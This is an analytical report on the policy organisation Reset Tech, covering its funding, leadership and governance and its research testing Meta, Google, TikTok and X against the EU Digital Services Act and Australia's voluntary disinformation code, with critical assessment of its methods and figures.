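# Reset Tech: research and campaigning on platforms and AI regulation

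## What Reset Tech is: origin, money, leadership and methods

Reset Tech is a not-for-profit policy organisation that investigates large online platforms, campaigns for laws to govern them and funds other groups that do similar work. Its projects include a study of Russian disinformation for the European Commission, investigations of advertising on social media, and papers on AI regulation. It works mainly in Europe and North America and has an affiliate, Reset.Tech Australia, with its own research and publications. In its early years it was called Reset.

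### From Luminate project to separate organisation

Two philanthropies, Luminate and the Sandler Foundation, started Reset Tech. Luminate is part of the Omidyar Group, through which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Pam Omidyar give money. The bankers Herbert and Marion Sandler created the Sandler Foundation. *Building an Internet that works for people*, Reset Tech's statement of its mission and structure, says the organisation was created in 2019 and spent its first years inside Luminate, with a headquarters in London. King and Scott, writing as the chief executives of Luminate and Reset, say it started in 2020. The founders probably decided to create it in 2019 and launched it in 2020.

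In its launch announcement, *Resetting the internet for democracy*, Luminate said that it would run Reset and that Ben Scott would lead it. Reset Tech now calls itself "fully independent", but InfluenceWatch's *Reset* describes it as "not a standalone organization but a fiscally-sponsored project" of Luminate Projects Limited, a British company that Luminate owns. A fiscally sponsored project has no legal existence of its own, so its host holds its money and signs its contracts. InfluenceWatch is an online encyclopedia of advocacy groups and their donors, published by the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank in Washington.

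That description was once correct but no longer holds. InfluenceWatch took it from Reset's own governance page in March 2023, and Policy Commons' *Reset* carries an early self-description that likewise calls it "a programme of Luminate Projects Limited". The American charity called Reset Tech dates from 6 January 2023, according to its first tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces. The British company followed on 5 July 2023. Companies House's *Company Overview for RESET TECH UK LIMITED (14982650)* lists it as a private company limited by guarantee, which means that it has no shareholders. Endole's *Reset Tech UK Limited*, drawn from the company's filings, names Scott and the managing director, Poppy Wood, rather than Luminate, as its "persons with significant control", the British legal term for whoever ultimately directs a company. King and Scott date Reset's departure from Luminate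 to 1 January 2024. InfluenceWatch revised parts of its entry after that date but left the old description unchanged.

So Reset Tech is right about its legal form, but some ties to Luminate remained. Luminate promised further support when the two separated, and *Inform. Reset. Unite*, a set of Reset Tech staff biographies from 2024, lists Scott as still a policy and advocacy adviser to Luminate.

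### Who pays

Besides its two founders, Reset Tech names the Omidyar Network, the Alfred Landecker Foundation, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Skoll Foundation as partners. It describes its income as "public service funding", though every funder on that list is a private philanthropy.

The list is also incomplete, most notably because it omits the Open Society network, the financier George Soros's philanthropies. Granted's *Reset Tech*, which compiles the tax filings of American foundations, lists a $2m grant from the Open Society Institute in 2024 to encourage "effective enforcement of the Digital Services Act", the EU's main law on online platforms, and $225,000 in general support from a sister foundation. The Packard Foundation's *Reset Tech* grant record adds two awards of $600,000, one in 2023 for a joint project against disinformation in the United States and one in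 2025 for Reset's American programme. There is less evidence for Reset's years inside Luminate, though Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, lists $5m from the Sandler Foundation to the Luminate Foundation for the "reset" project.

The American charity's income rose from $1.15m in 2023 to $11.0m in 2024, its first year of independence. Its 2024 return, as reproduced by Siviq, omits the donors' names, as American law allows. A public charity must add up the part of each large donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. For 2023 and 2024 together, Reset Tech put that sum at $9.2m out of $11.8m, so at most eleven donors can have exceeded the 2% threshold. More than half of the charity's 2024 spending went to Europe, so its accounts largely reflect European work too. The British company is much smaller, with a turnover of £1.57m in 2024.

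### Who runs it

Scott came to Reset from Luminate, where he was director of policy and advocacy. According to Reset Tech's *Inform. Reset. Unite* as it stood in March 2026, he had earlier advised Hillary Clinton on innovation at the US State Department, coordinated the technology policy group of her 2016 presidential campaign, and led the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a technology policy think tank in Berlin. He has also worked for Bernie Sanders in Congress and for the media reform group Free Press. Critics who call the organisation left of centre can cite that record and several American colleagues who came from Democratic campaigns and offices.

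Wood spent two years in Downing Street advising on public appointments and technology policy, and ran technology advisory businesses. She joined Reset Tech in 2020 and led its policy work in Britain, Canada and Australia. SXSW London's *Poppy Wood* credits her with working closely with policymakers on Britain's Online Safety Act and on the News Media Bargaining Code, Australia's scheme to make platforms pay for news. She became managing director in 2024. Rys Farthing, the director of research, has a doctorate from Oxford and held policy posts at two children's rights groups, the 5Rights Foundation in Britain and Fairplay in the United States. Grantable's *Reset Tech*, a funder profile last updated in October 2026, still lists Scott as chief executive. The March listing is the latest source for Wood's and Farthing's roles.

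### Research, advocacy and grants

Reset Tech divides its work into research, policy and advocacy, and funding. The researchers collect evidence of harm on platforms, much of it from publicly available sources. One team tracks foreign influence operations, and others handle data science and policy research. The advocates propose laws and industry standards and press governments to enforce existing laws.

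In 2024 the American charity paid out $4.2m in grants, over 40% of its spending. It gave $2.36m of this to fifteen American groups and the rest abroad. The largest grant, $550,000, went to Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy. In 2023 the charity made only two grants. The larger was $400,000 to Media Matters for America, a liberal media watchdog, recorded as support for its "research and analysis of American media markets". Recipients must submit a project budget and recent accounts beforehand and report afterwards on how they used the money.

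Reset Tech's sister body, Reset Tech Action, handles lobbying in the United States. American law limits how much a charity may lobby, and Reset Tech reported no lobbying in its 2024 return. Reset Tech Action has a different tax status, which gives it more freedom to lobby. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Reset Tech Action* connects it with the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms responsible for the safety of minors. The separation between the two bodies is more legal than practical, since Scott is president of both and Wood is an officer or director of both, according to Grantable's *Reset Tech Action*.

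When Reset Tech tests whether a platform obeys the Digital Services Act, it is testing compliance with a law it campaigned for, and at least one donor has paid it to encourage enforcement. Readers therefore have reason to check how the researchers chose their samples and to look for a second source before treating a result as settled. But this doesn't justify dismissing a finding, because a test that others can repeat is as good as its method, whoever paid for it.

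Apparent agreement among campaigners needs similar care. SumOfUs, a group that campaigns against corporations, received $150,000 from Reset Tech in 2024, and its executive director sat on Reset's advisory council in 2023. The charity's directors confirmed in the return that they had no conflicts of interest in its grants, and an advisory council is not a board. Still, a letter signed by Reset Tech and three of its grantees represents fewer than four independent opinions.

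Claims about Reset's influence call for the most caution. King and Scott count "supporting the passage" of the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act among Reset's successes. It is easy to show that Reset supported both laws, but governments, parliaments and hundreds of other groups also worked on them, and King and Scott offer no evidence that either law would have come out differently without Reset.

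### The Global Disinformation Index

Reset Tech's funding of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) has drawn it into a political quarrel. GDI, a British non-profit founded in 2018, rates news sites for their risk of carrying disinformation and supplies the ratings to the advertising industry so that advertisers can avoid sites that score badly. InfluenceWatch lists Reset among GDI's funders, along with Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and the British government. Reset Tech also reported in its 2024 return that it gave $200,000 to a European recipient as "core funding for GDI". The form omits the names of foreign grantees, but the initials almost certainly refer to the Global Disinformation Index.

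In February 2023 the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative American outlet, began a series called *Disinformation Inc*. It accused GDI of secretly feeding "conservative website blacklists" to advertising companies to shut down speech GDI disliked. Republican members of Congress, including Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, took up the accusation. The news that the US State Department had funded GDI made matters worse for the group, because the American constitution restricts government action against lawful speech. The *Washington Examiner* then wrote about GDI's donors, including Luminate, which had given GDI $600,000 in 2018. The newspaper quoted a researcher at the Capital Research Center, which publishes InfluenceWatch, on the importance of knowing who funds a group.

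The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) describes itself differently. Its *GDI Primer* (2020) gives its principles as "neutrality, independence and transparency". In an interview for EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, GDI explained that automated networks place advertisements on sites whether or not the advertiser knows or wants it. On this view, ratings give advertisers a choice they lacked, and no website is entitled to advertising. These are general accounts of GDI's work, not replies to the *Examiner*. They answer one half of the charge better than the other, because advertisers may spend their money where they like, but a publisher that cannot see its rating has no way to contest it.

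Reset Tech does not mention GDI in its statements of mission and structure. It made its 2024 grant a year after the controversy broke, so it knew of the criticism when it gave the money.

### From democracy to child safety

Luminate launched Reset to deal with hate speech, disinformation and polarisation, and to make technology companies "work for democracy rather than against it". In evidence to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, Reset called itself "a philanthropic initiative working to improve the health of democratic information ecosystems". After becoming independent, it still spoke of resetting "the connection between media and democracy". On its website, Reset Tech now describes itself as an organisation for "children, consumers, and public safety", and that summary no longer includes the word "democracy". Reset Tech also no longer lists Australia among the places where it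 mainly works.

The emphasis has changed more than the subject. In its older mission statement, Reset Tech already complained that children were addicted to smartphones, and King and Scott listed child welfare beside election integrity. Reset Tech does not explain the new wording. One plausible reason is political. The GDI affair showed how quickly work on disinformation can become partisan in the United States, whereas the Kids Online Safety Act had a Democratic sponsor in the Senate and a Republican one in the House.

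### The legal ideas behind the work

Reset Tech's proposals usually start from the design of a social media service, while public argument is mostly about whether a platform should take down single posts and who decides. Suppose a thirteen-year-old looks up a diet and the app then shows her forty videos about fasting. Each video may be lawful, so a rule about content would not remove any of them. But a design rule can cover the recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees next, and require the company to find out how it affects young users. When Australian politicians debated age limits for social media in late 2024, Reset.Tech Australia was among those arguing that long-term safety would also need a "product safety" style regime, modelled on the rules for physical goods.

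Supporters like this approach partly because it keeps officials from ruling on individual speech. It doesn't do so completely, because somebody must still decide which outcomes count as harm. When the supposed harm is to public debate, that decision is nearly as contentious as removing a post.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, has rules of both kinds. Services that host users' material must let people report illegal items and deal with the reports. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the heaviest duties. The European Commission designates and supervises these platforms.

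Article 34 requires these platforms to assess their "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The term covers harms across society that arise from a service's design or use. The law names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
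- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changing its recommender system or how it sells advertising. Article 40 lets regulators demand data to check compliance. It also lets approved researchers apply through a national regulator for internal data, and lets researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit groups, access data that is already public on the platform. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover for a breach.

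The law's weak point is the word "reasonable", because it sets no figure for how much a company must reduce its risks. The company also writes the first assessment of those risks, so outside tests give the regulator valuable evidence to check against the company's account. These tests rarely prove a breach on their own, because a platform can let some harmful posts through and still have taken reasonable measures.

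Under co-regulation, an industry drafts its own code of practice and a public regulator registers or supervises it. Supporters argue that companies know their systems better than officials do and can write workable rules faster. Critics argue that the industry sets the standards it will have to meet, and that a regulator that can only accept or reject a finished text has little say over the details. Much then depends on whether the regulator may write the rules itself when a draft falls short.

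The duty of care comes from the law of negligence, under which a person must take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Will Perrin, a former British civil servant, adapted it to social media in work for the Carnegie UK Trust in 2018 and 2019. They compared a platform to a workplace or a public venue. British law requires whoever runs such a place to look for dangers and deal with them, rather than listing every possible hazard. They proposed the same duty for platforms, enforced by a regulator so that injured users would not have to sue one by one.

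The British government took up the idea in a policy paper of April 2019. By the time Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, the single general duty had become a series of narrower ones, chiefly on illegal content and the protection of children. Critics of the general duty had objected that a company facing a vague duty and a large fine would remove lawful speech to be safe. Its defenders answer that it applies to systems, not individual posts, and that a list of specific duties leaves out harms the drafters did not foresee.

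## Testing platforms against the EU's Digital Services Act

The DSA sets no method for measuring the systemic risks that platforms must assess and reduce. Reset Tech, then called Reset, proposed one in a study of Russian disinformation, which the European Commission published on 30 August 2023 as *Digital Services Act* (2023). Its later investigations are narrower and mostly concern advertising on Facebook. In these, as in the study, Reset Tech collected public data, compared it with the platform's own rules and argued that the discrepancies showed the company had failed in its duties.

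### Turning the duty into a measurement

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Reset Tech organised analysts and civil society groups across Europe to monitor pro-Kremlin accounts. From this work it compiled a list of more than 2,200 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, TikTok and Telegram. About half were "Kremlin-backed", meaning state media, government bodies such as embassies, and people who worked for either. The rest were "Kremlin-aligned" outlets and influencers, who had no open tie to the Russian state but repeated its account of the war. The researchers gathered nearly seven million posts from December 2021 to December 2022, in Russian and, by their count, eleven official EU languages, though their footnote lists thirteen.

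They first judged how severe the content was, using an adapted version of the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance on distinguishing free expression from incitement to hatred. Its five points are the context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and form of the message, the size and nature of the audience, and the likelihood of harm. Russian state media scored badly on all five because they were government channels addressing large audiences during a war of aggression, with material that included incitement and deliberate falsehood.

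The researchers then measured reach by counting followers, views, likes, comments and shares, and compared April to November 2022 with the twelve weeks before the invasion. They weighed severity and reach on a sliding scale, so a direct call to kill Ukrainians could be a systemic risk even with few readers, while a routine falsehood could be one only with many. The scale has no numbers, so two careful analysts could disagree about the same account. The researchers accepted that they could not measure risk in absolute terms and hoped that repeated cases would build a body of precedent.

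The last step was to find out whether the platforms' countermeasures worked. Only Twitter had measures for every type of Kremlin-backed account, and under Elon Musk it later withdrew many of them. To see how companies enforced their rules, the researchers ran three kinds of test:

- **Reporting posts.** In summer 2022 the team used software to find violent posts, had local experts confirm that they broke the rules, and reported them through the ordinary user buttons. It did this on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter in five Central and Eastern European languages. Facebook removed about 20% within a week, from 8% in Hungarian to 28% in Bulgarian and Ukrainian. YouTube gave no feedback at all.
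- **Checking blocks.** In February 2023 the team checked whether accounts of Russian outlets under EU sanctions were still accessible in the EU. YouTube had blocked all of them, while Facebook had missed 9% and TikTok 43%.
- **Tracing recommendations.** The team counted how many people interacted with an account without following it, as a rough sign that the recommender system had shown them its posts. After Twitter stopped recommending Russian government accounts, the number of non-followers engaging with the Russian foreign ministry fell by about half.

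The samples in the first test were small (Twitter's had 50 comments), so the differences between languages are only suggestive. The third test has some outside support, because Twitter reported a 49% fall in the number of accounts engaging with Russian government tweets. But people also find posts through searches and links, and some of the accounts may be fake.

### What 16 billion views can show

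According to the study's best-known figures, Kremlin-backed accounts that remained open in the EU had an audience of at least 165 million and drew at least 16 billion views. With the blocked accounts included, the totals rise to 220 million and 19 billion.

The audience figure is a sum of followers, so somebody who follows the same embassy on Facebook and Telegram counts twice. The researchers say they could not calculate the number of unique users. The figure can also include people outside the EU, because an account that is accessible there can have followers anywhere, including Russia.

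A view records only that a platform displayed a post or played a video, not that the viewer believed the message or would have thought differently without it. Some viewers will have already agreed with it, and others will have been journalists or opponents. The researchers studied only effects on the platforms, so their numbers are good evidence of how widely the Kremlin could spread its material but weak evidence of its influence on opinion.

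The researchers' verdict that the platforms' efforts were "unsuccessful" also needs qualifying. Average views of pro-Kremlin content fell by 84% on Facebook and 65% on Instagram, which the researchers attributed mainly to Russia blocking both services and the EU imposing sanctions on state media. Meanwhile, pro-Kremlin audiences grew by 88% on YouTube and 308% on Telegram. The case for failure therefore rests largely on audiences moving from restricted accounts to unrestricted ones and from the big platforms to Telegram. That finding is useful, but it is an awkward test of the DSA because Telegram was not a very large online platform under the law and Meta cannot moderate another company's service. The DSA's risk duties also did not yet apply in 2022, so the study shows how the companies' conduct might have fared under the law, not that they broke it.

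### Objections on free speech and authorship

In *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning for Freedom*, Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023) argued that the study could lead to excessive restrictions on lawful speech. Both were then fellows of The Future of Free Speech, a research group. They published their criticism in Tech Policy Press, which received a large grant from Reset Tech the following year.

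Barata and Calvet-Bademunt first objected to the study's use of the Rabat test, which deals with incitement to hatred. Human rights law protects such speech less than other speech, but most of the posts in the study were probably legal. The test also covers the likelihood of harm outside the platform, and they found no clear evidence that such harm was likely in the study, which relies heavily on audience figures. Their other objection was to the choice of accounts. An outlet could count as Kremlin-aligned just for repeating Russian narratives, and the researchers treated anything it published as a potential risk. One of the researchers' examples of disinformation was the claim that Europe would run out of gas that winter. The claim turned out to be wrong, but many people with no interest in helping Russia had the same worry.

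The researchers partly addressed this in the study. They wrote that they did not mean companies should have banned or demoted every Kremlin-aligned account, and they recommended measuring how often moderators act against the wrong posts. They also had in mind milder steps than removal, such as recommending a post less often. But evidence of harm is still missing, and a company that fears a large fine may still hide more than the researchers intended.

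Barata and Calvet-Bademunt also complained that they had to learn from the *New York Times* who had prepared the study. The cover carries only the Commission's name, and the web page announcing the study, the European Commission's *Digital Services Act study* (2023), credits unnamed "independent experts". The complaint is slightly overstated, because the text names Reset as the organiser of the monitoring. But Reset had campaigned for the DSA and was now proposing how to enforce it, so the study should have stated clearly who wrote it.

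The law leaves room for this dispute because it does not settle when a falsehood becomes a systemic risk. Article 34 lists harm to civic debate, elections and public security, but does not mention disinformation. Reset Tech's researchers based their answer on recital 84, part of the law's explanatory preamble, under which platforms should consider material that is "not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks". The Commission did not make that answer binding, and published the study with a notice that the views were the authors' own.

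### The fake pages

Reset Tech's *Under the Radar* (2023) began with 306 pro-Russian political advertisements in Facebook's ad library, its public archive of ads. About 90 anonymous pages had paid for them, under names such as "Delightful er3" and "Great hq7". The researchers noticed that the names combined a synonym for "beautiful" with two or three characters and a digit. They searched Facebook for names of this kind using 51 such synonyms and by June 2023 had found more than 242,000 pages.

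Besides having names in common, many of the pages used stock pictures of hearts or flowers, and about 118,000 had published a photograph of a meal with a recipe in Russian as their second post. These similarities are hard to explain unless software created the pages in bulk, though Reset Tech could not identify who ran it.

Over 99.5% of the network's 242,000 pages were dormant and held in reserve, and only 750 had run advertisements. These ads, some political and others promoting scams, ran in at least 32 countries. The political ads in Germany and France appeared on screens at least about 2.5 million times and earned Meta between $3,200 and $32,300. The range is wide because Facebook reports small budgets only as "less than $100". Reset Tech's summary puts the network's spending at "tens of thousands of euros", which only the upper end of that range supports.

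Meta had known about the operation since September 2022, when it identified 703 pages. Reset Tech calculates that the network already had more than 40,000 by then. Reset Tech's method for finding the other pages is simple enough for Meta to have used. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications separately reported on the same political campaign, so Reset Tech isn't the only source for its existence.

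A broader search, for names such as "Sneaky cat", returned about 344,000 more pages. Reset Tech checked 400 of the names by hand and judged 1.25% to be false matches.

### Moldova

Reset Tech's *Profiting from Propaganda* concerns Moldova's presidential election and its referendum on the EU. Ilan Shor, a pro-Kremlin politician and oligarch, advertised his party on his official page until the United States imposed sanctions on him in October 2022. The campaign then moved to fake pages. Reset Tech mapped more than 150 of them, some with deepfake videos of President Maia Sandu. It estimated that the campaign had paid Meta up to €300,000 over 18 months, almost a quarter of all spending on political advertising on Facebook in Moldova since August 2020.

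The €300,000 is an upper limit. Moldova is outside the EU, so the DSA does not cover advertising shown only to Moldovans. The case is indirectly relevant to the DSA because pages from the same network ran propaganda and scams aimed at people in the EU. According to Reset Tech, Meta acted against some of the ads and advertisers but let most of the ads run until their budgets were spent.

### Estimating what a sanctioned firm paid Meta

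Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real newspapers, was one of the users of these fake pages. The Social Design Agency, a Russian firm close to the Kremlin, ran the operation. The EU sanctioned the firm in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. In 2024 an anonymous source leaked thousands of the firm's files to the newspapers *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi Estonia.

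*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) used the leak to estimate how much Meta had earned from the firm since the EU sanctions. Atanasova works for Reset Tech, and the other two are from AI Forensics and CheckFirst, which also investigate online platforms.

They first linked the firm to particular ads by using image-matching software to compare the 452 cartoons in the leak with 6,220 ads that had usable pictures. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 ads. On 3 April 2024, for example, Meta showed French users two ads with cartoons that the firm's artists had made the day before. These matches are the most persuasive evidence in the report because they tie dated ads to a firm already under EU and American sanctions.

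The researchers estimated the cost of the ads less directly. The leak included 480 screenshots of the page where Facebook advertisers manage their campaigns. They covered May to July 2022 and recorded at least 15.2 million impressions, or showings of an ad, at a cost of about $48,000. The researchers used the individual screenshots to calculate an average price of $3.22 per thousand impressions. They then took more than 8,000 Doppelgänger ads that AI Forensics had found in Meta's ad library between August 2023 and October 2024. The library gives the reach of each ad but not its exact price, so they multiplied the reach by the 2022 price.

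| Period, as labelled in the report | Estimated payments to Meta |
|---|---|
| 17 August to September 2023 | $35,381 |
| October to December 2023 | $78,373 |
| January to March 2024 | $87,173 |
| April to July 2024 | $129,689 |
| Total | $330,616 |

The total implies a combined reach of about 103 million, counting many people more than once. The report's summary gives a slightly higher total of at least about $338,000. About $138,000 of the money came after the American sanctions.

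Bouchaud and colleagues put the statistical error at $2,300, but this leaves out the main uncertainty, whether 2022 prices still applied. If the average price had been a fifth lower, the total would be $66,000 lower. The cartoons also tie only 360 ads directly to the firm. The estimate includes thousands more ads because they belonged to Doppelgänger.

Other errors would make the total too low. The researchers will have missed some ads. The $3.22 also looks like the price per thousand impressions rather than per thousand people reached, since $48,000 for 15.2 million impressions comes to $3.16 per thousand. One person can see an ad several times, so multiplying that price by reach would underestimate spending. A few hundred thousand dollars is a reasonable estimate, but the data do not justify calling $338,000 a minimum.

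The report says only that the approvals "might suggest potential non-compliance" with sanctions law, and the firm hid behind fake accounts. Meta had reported on the operation since 2022 and wrote in early 2024 that its blocks were forcing the firm to use cruder methods. The leak partly supports this. In June 2024 the firm's staff noted that political advertising on Facebook was "100% disabled" in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They also collected foreign press coverage of Doppelgänger for a report on their achievements. Publishing large, loosely explained audience figures can therefore help the propagandists advertise their success.

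### Miracle cures

Reset Tech's most recent large investigation, *Clickbait Cures* (April 2026), concerns health products. The team started with about 20 supplements and added others sold by the same advertisers or linked websites, until it had 390. Health authorities and consumer organisations had issued warnings about 76 of them. The team then searched Meta's ad library for product names, known advertisers and stock phrases such as "Why are the pharmacies silent?". It collected 350,549 Facebook ads from 22,320 pages.

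Many of the ads promised to cure chronic diseases, and some used the names or faces of real doctors. The most alarming were 1,221 ads that attacked metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, and offered supplements instead, because patients who believed them could come to serious harm.

The Facebook ads had a combined reach of 878 million in the EU, roughly twice its population. Reset Tech explains that this figure adds up the audience of every ad, so a person who saw twenty ads may count twenty times. The metformin ads, most of which Meta deleted, had a reach of 860,000. According to The Star's *Facebook has a health scam problem* (2026), it is unclear how many people saw or clicked on the health ads.

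The team found only 2,073 Google ads for the listed products, but the low count does not mean Google polices such ads better. The researchers could not search Google's archive by an ad's wording, so they had to look up advertisers and web domains instead. They also built their list by following suspicious sellers, so the results show a large trade but not what share of health advertising is deceptive. The results also do not show how much deceptive advertising the companies stop.

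Meta told The Irish Times that it forbids misleading ads for cures of incurable diseases and was investigating the findings (*Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims*, 2026). Google replied that it blocks "the vast majority" of ads that break its policies before anyone sees them. That may well be true, though outsiders cannot check it. Both companies said that they act swiftly to remove content and ban advertisers, but Reset Tech found that they mostly delete single ads and do not systematically remove the advertisers, who can then place new ones. Reset Tech had made the same complaint about Meta in *Clickbait Cures* (2024), a note on the same trade.

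Reset Tech calls the companies' failure a "direct violation" of Articles 34 and 35, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. To judge whether their measures were reasonable, a regulator would also need to know how many ads the companies blocked and what stricter checks would cost. Reset Tech had no access to that information.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the DSA on 30 April 2024. Eunews (2024) reported that the case covered four areas, the first being deceptive advertising and disinformation. Another is Meta's demotion of political content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU probes Meta’s political-content policies* (2024). The other two, according to EUbusiness, are the lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time and the systems through which users report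 illegal content and complain about decisions.

The Commission suspects Meta both of letting deceptive political material through and of wrongly limiting political content. This partly answers the worry about free speech, since a company can also break the law by hiding too much. The point about monitoring affects Reset Tech's own methods, because Meta was closing CrowdTangle, the tool that had supplied the Facebook and Instagram data for the 2023 study.

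The Commission has since pursued Meta over matters other than advertising. PPC Land's *EU catches Meta letting under-13s slip through on Instagram and Facebook* describes earlier action over Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and procedures that leave researchers with partial or unreliable data. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) issued preliminary findings, in a separate case opened on 16 May 2024, that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120m, against X in December 2025. Meta's €200m fine in April 2025 was for breaching a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

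The clearest official acknowledgement of Reset Tech's evidence is still the European Commission page of August 2023. There the Commission calls the disinformation study "one of the many sources" that officials can consider when they examine platforms' risk assessments. The page does not show that officials relied on the study against Meta. By April 2024 the Commission could also draw on VIGINUM's report, Meta's own accounts of Doppelgänger and other researchers' work, so it had grounds to investigate Meta's advertising without Reset Tech's evidence.

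## Australia: the campaign against rules written by industry

In Europe, Reset Tech could test platforms against the DSA. Australia had no equivalent law, so Reset.Tech Australia tested the companies against their own policies and a voluntary code that their trade association had written. It used the results to argue that a public regulator should write the rules.

### The Australian affiliate

Reset.Tech Australia was running experiments on Facebook by March 2020. Reset Australia's *Submission on the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation* describes the group as "the Australian affiliate of Reset". Chris Cooper was its executive director in December 2020. According to *Alice Dawkins*, an undated Tech Policy Press profile, Dawkins is executive director and came from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. Rys Farthing, now Reset Tech's director of research, led the research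 and co-wrote the main studies.

Reset.Tech Australia may no longer be active. The newest item on its website dates from 12 August 2025, and a year later the site had no announcement that the group had closed or moved.

### Teenagers as an advertising audience

In 2021 Facebook's advertising tool let anyone choose an audience by age and interest and see how many people a given budget would reach. In *Profiling Children for Advertising*, Williams, McIntosh and Farthing (2021) used it to look up Australians aged 13 to 17, a group Facebook estimated at about 740,000 people. For each interest, they entered a budget of A$100 and used the estimated reach to calculate the price per thousand people.

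| Interest | Potential audience aged 13–17 | Estimated cost of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 52,000 | A$3.03 |
| Gambling | 14,000 | A$11.24 |
| Extreme weight loss | 3,600 | A$38.46 |
| Cigarettes | Fewer than 1,000 | A$138.50 |

The report's summary gives a different price for smoking, A$127.88, but the exact price matters less than the fact that Facebook offered these categories at all. If a group is so small that A$100 reaches fewer than 1,000 people, the price per thousand must be above A$100. The high figure therefore reflects the size of the audience and doesn't show that Facebook charged extra for young smokers.

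The researchers then wrote ads that were plainly unsuitable for children, including one that encouraged girls to chat with wealthy men, and submitted them for Instagram. They scheduled the ads months ahead and deleted them before anyone saw them. Facebook approved seven of the nine ads pictured in the report and rejected two about smoking, so it was reviewing the ads in some way.

The ads never ran, so the test could not show whether a later check would have caught them. Facebook replied that it reviews ads "before and after they run", according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. The Project, an American watchdog, repeated the experiment in the United States and got approval to target the same ages with ads about pills, eating disorders and dating services.

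On 27 July 2021, three months after the Australian report, Facebook announced that advertisers worldwide could target under-18s only by age, gender and location. Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021) credited "youth advocates" with persuading the company that teenagers might not be equipped to opt out of targeting on their own, but didn't name Reset. Britain was also about to enforce a children's data code, which *How Facebook still targets surveillance ads to teens* (Ho and Farthing, 2021) suggests as a motive. The Australian test probably added to the pressure, but wasn't the only source.

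Ho and Farthing argued that Facebook had merely handed the targeting from advertisers to its own software. Working with a journalist, they created three accounts, one for a 13-year-old and two for 16-year-olds, and visited websites containing Facebook's tracking code. Facebook recorded the visits for all three. The researchers also wanted to see whether this data changed the ads on the accounts, but they reported no result. MediaPost's *Democrats Demand Answers From Facebook About Ad Targeting To Teens* pointed out that their evidence shows that Facebook collected the data, but not that it used the data to target ads.

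In Next TV's *Groups Say Facebook Continues Teen-Targeted Ads*, a Facebook spokesman said the company did not use data from other websites and apps to personalise ads for under-18s. The denial did not cover teenagers' activity on Facebook and Instagram. In *Continuing to Create Age-Appropriate Ad Experiences for Teens* (2023), Meta promised that the posts and pages teenagers had liked would no longer influence their ads, which implies that they had until then. So Ho and Farthing were partly right about the software, though their experiment had not proved it.

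The Australian government was then planning a children's privacy code that industry would draft. In *Facebook still misusing young people's data*, Reset Australia cited the new study as a reason not to let Facebook help write the code.

### The disinformation code

The Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, had already written one code at the government's request. Companies that sign DIGI's voluntary *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) commit to safeguards against false information and publish a yearly "transparency report" on what they have done. In Reset Tech Australia's *Google, Facebook's weak disinformation code sets Australia up to repeat failures*, Cooper called the draft a watered-down version of an EU code that had failed.

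DIGI later added a complaints committee with independent members. DIGI's managing director, Sunita Bose, said this would bring "independent oversight from experts, and public accountability", NDTV reported. The committee soon had to decide two complaints from Reset.Tech Australia, both arising from a referendum.

### Testing the platforms during the Voice referendum

On 14 October 2023 Australians voted on whether to write an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice to Parliament, into the constitution. Reset.Tech Australia used the referendum campaign to test whether platforms followed their own rules, with funding from the Susan McKinnon Foundation. *Functioning or Failing* (Farthing and Dawkins, 2024) collects the results.

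For the main test, the researchers found posts making claims that professional fact-checkers had already rejected, such as that Australian elections were rigged or the referendum was illegal. They monitored the posts for a week, reported those still online and monitored them again. In a separate test, they submitted ads with false voting information, including a referendum date of 31 November, and cancelled them once the platforms had approved or rejected them.

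| Platform | Posts tested (two rounds) | Removed or labelled after reporting | False ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25 and 22 | 32% and 9% | 7 of 10 |
| Facebook | 24 and 35 | 0% and 0% | 19 of 20 |
| X | 50 and 50 | 0% and 0% | 15 of 15 |
| Google | Not tested | Not tested | 15 of 15 |

The ad results are the stronger ones. Facebook rejected only one ad, which the researchers had themselves declared political, because they had not registered as political advertisers. Some platforms answered that they check ads again later, a step the researchers would have missed by cancelling. Farthing and Dawkins replied that this did not match the companies' public descriptions of their review process. The researchers could have settled the matter only by running the ads, which they had good reason not to do.

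Facebook's zeros in the moderation test are harder to interpret because its policy was to show such posts to fewer people, not necessarily to remove or label them. The researchers noted that the posts' reach kept growing, but a demoted post can still gain readers at a slower rate.

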